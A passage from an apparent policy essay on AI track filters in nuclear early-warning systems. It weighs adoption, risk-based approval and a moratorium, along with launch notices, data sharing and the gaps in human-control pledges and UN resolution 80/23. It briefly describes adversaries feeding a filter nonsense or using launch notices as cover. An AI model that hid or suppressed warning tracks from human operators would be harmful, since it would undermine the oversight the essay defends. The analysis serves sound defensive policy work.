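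Finally, crews should be able to switch the filter off. This is hard if they have come to depend on it. If new satellites increased the number of tracks fivefold, operators without a filter would face a new track about every 80 seconds. Crews therefore need regular practice without the filter, and enough staff to cope. An opponent might also feed the filter nonsense at the start of an attack so that the crew would switch it off. Switching to a simpler, older filter would then do less damage than having none.

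### Whether saved time will go to deliberation

Removing false tracks mainly saves operators' labour but leaves most of the wait for radar. Faster fusion of sensor data could save some minutes, and Higgins wants leaders to use any time saved to make better-informed decisions. Hays likewise puts resilience ahead of speed and warns that automation could lead people to act before other sensors have corroborated the first report.

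Military organisations have reasons to use the time differently. Hruby and Miller describe a system that alerts leaders before a second sensor confirms the launch, if satellites have already observed preparations at the site. Leaders would gain time to think and could change course if confirmation never came. But forces may react to the first alert, as Strategic Air Command did in March 1980. An opponent may also respond to better warning by building weapons that arrive sooner or are harder to track.

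A government can decide in advance who gets the time a filter saves. The best use is probably to wait for a second sensor. In Marsh's model, saving two minutes would give a president who waited for radar up to four and a half minutes, instead of two and a half, to decide about a submarine-launched missile. Commanders could check whether the saved time was being used as intended by comparing how quickly officers made recommendations in exercises before and after the filter was introduced. If they made them two minutes sooner with the filter, all the saved time would have gone to responding faster.

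### Adoption, approval by risk, or a moratorium

These requirements assume that a government wants learned software in its warning system. US commanders generally want it, as long as people decide on nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making". According to Hruby and Miller, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, wanted in 2020 for people to supervise missile detection without having to act at each step, so that the system could work at machine speed.

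Chris McGuire, a former US official, argues for adoption in the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*. He calls a ban on AI throughout nuclear command systems "profoundly wrong" because AI could greatly improve detection and early warning, and he would restrict it only in the decision to use nuclear weapons. But a filter can influence that decision by changing what leaders hear. Messmer's support depends on whether AI gives leaders more time, and she worries that people may lack the time or information to challenge a wrong answer.

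The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes approving each use according to its risk. Defence and nuclear agencies would write a common framework, which Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply. This would involve both nuclear and AI specialists, but Strategic Command would be helping to judge systems that it wanted to use. The memo also sets no acceptable error rates.

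Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists six conditions that make an AI application less risky. They give quite different results for a track filter and for a program that judges whether an attack is under way:

| Lin's condition | Filter that marks doubtful tracks | Program that judges whether an attack is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | No, though an operator may catch them | No |
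| Businesses use something similar | Partly, in other kinds of anomaly detection | No close equivalent |
| People have time to review the output | Minutes at most | Minutes at most |
| Testers know the right answer | Yes, for most launches | No, because it depends on intentions and there are no past attacks |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes, if crews practise | Only if people still make their own assessment |
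| Something can limit the damage from a failure | Yes, if the track and raw data remain | Only if leaders wait for independent evidence |

Lin also argues that an AI that combined all warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 test data for a real attack. That depends on where the AI got its data, because one with direct feeds from the satellites and radars could have exposed the error.

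In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024), Alice Saltini and Yanliang Pan proposed a more numerical version of risk-based approval, borrowed from the regulation of civil nuclear power. Governments would set a limit on the chance of an accident and let designers show how they would meet it. This has the advantage of covering the whole system, including its people. But no test could confirm that a system met a limit of, say, one accidental launch in a million years. Analysts would have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts, and shared errors could make their estimate far too low.

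A moratorium would keep opaque models, whose reasoning people cannot follow, out of warning systems until developers could explain them. Hays comes fairly close to supporting one. He rates launch-on-warning decisions based on opaque or unverified models as high risk and considers systems without transparency or outside scrutiny unacceptable in nuclear operations. But he rates the automated sorting of information in command centres as only medium risk, so he might allow a track filter. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that AI for early warning should be transparent and understandable, and that no such systems yet existed. Applied strictly, that requirement would have meant a moratorium, although they also thought AI could make current warning systems more stabilising if governments managed the risks.

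The best argument for a moratorium is that testing cannot cover an attack, so people need some other reason to trust the model. Messmer adds that rules-based software gives consistent results, while a neural network's decision may be impossible to replicate. This objection is weaker for a filter, because a network that has stopped learning will normally give the same answer to the same data. Hand-written rules can also fail in unforeseen ways, and in NASA's meteor search they produced more false positives and more false negatives than a learned classifier. A government could compromise by allowing simpler models with a few understandable inputs and excluding large neural networks.

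### Changing launch policy and sharing launch data

Some of the most effective ways to make false alarms less dangerous are changes to nuclear posture rather than better software. If a president would not retaliate before the first nuclear explosions, a false missile warning alone could not trigger a launch. Lin points out that removing land-based missiles from silos would reduce the danger of false warnings, because the president would no longer have to launch them before an attack destroyed them. He takes no position on whether to do so. Hruby and Miller doubt that faster warning is necessarily the best way to gain decision time. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert, according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*.

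Defenders of launch on warning reply that an opponent might be tempted to attack if it expected to destroy the silos and command centres before the missiles could be launched. Missile submarines at sea weaken that argument, since many would probably survive, but they would still need orders. Waiting would also make a false report of a nuclear explosion more dangerous. And a president who promised to wait could abandon that promise within minutes, so other countries might not rely on it.

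Launch notices are less controversial. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches and to specify the launch and impact areas. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement from 2002, members agree to announce missile and space launches, but China has not joined. A notice is useless if it never reaches the radar crew, as happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995. Governments could exchange notices in a form that warning software can read automatically.

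A filter should not treat a launch notice as proof that a launch is harmless, because an attacker could announce a test as cover. It should use the notice to lower a track's priority only if the place, time and heading all match, and never to delete the track. If an announced rocket leaves its expected path, the software should alert the operator.

Sharing live warning data would go further than exchanging notices. Russian officers sat beside Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado around New Year 2000, when both governments feared that computer date errors might cause false alarms. In June 2000 the two countries agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Shared data could quickly show that a warning came from a falling satellite or another country's test. The data would be less convincing in a severe crisis, because a country planning an attack could falsify it.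 Governments also worry that sharing reveals what their sensors can detect. Notices and shared data would have done little about the faulty chip of 1980, so they complement filters and equipment checks.

### How far official promises reach warning software

In 2022, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to *informing* the president's nuclear decisions. McGuire recalls suggesting a commitment on AI in 2021 and finding that defence officials thought the idea odd. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise to the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

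The word "informing" in the promise to keep a human in the "loop" could cover a filter that decides what officers see, but Lin finds it unclear whether the "loop" includes the assessment of warning data. He imagines a fully automated chain from the sensors to a confident recommendation. A president who made the final decision would technically satisfy the promise, but would have no other information with which to question the recommendation.

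In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", but their statement did not cover the software that informs that decision. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that he would not call the statement an agreement, because the two governments had only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting.

US law has a similar gap. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 is a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. As Hays quotes it, it mentions weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision. None of these would cover preventing a filter from hiding a launch, except on a very broad reading of "nuclear safeguards".

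The widest international text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 (2025), which deals with the dangers of building AI into the systems that command nuclear weapons. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on how they will ensure this. The resolution is not legally binding and does not define human control. It also does not mention warning systems by name, though they would fall within the US definition of nuclear command, control and communications.

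The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Britain and France voted against it even though it cites their own promise of human control. The US objection to "centralized control over a critical technology", quoted in Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), was to a companion resolution on military AI in general.

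Diplomacy in 2026 did little to close the gap. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the NPT review conference ended in May without consensus, and so without an agreed commitment on AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states voted in the General Assembly in October for negotiations on autonomous weapons, but a warning filter is not a weapon. India told the Assembly's disarmament committee that AI in nuclear command and control raised "real questions", but the principle it endorsed, that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, also leaves out warning software.
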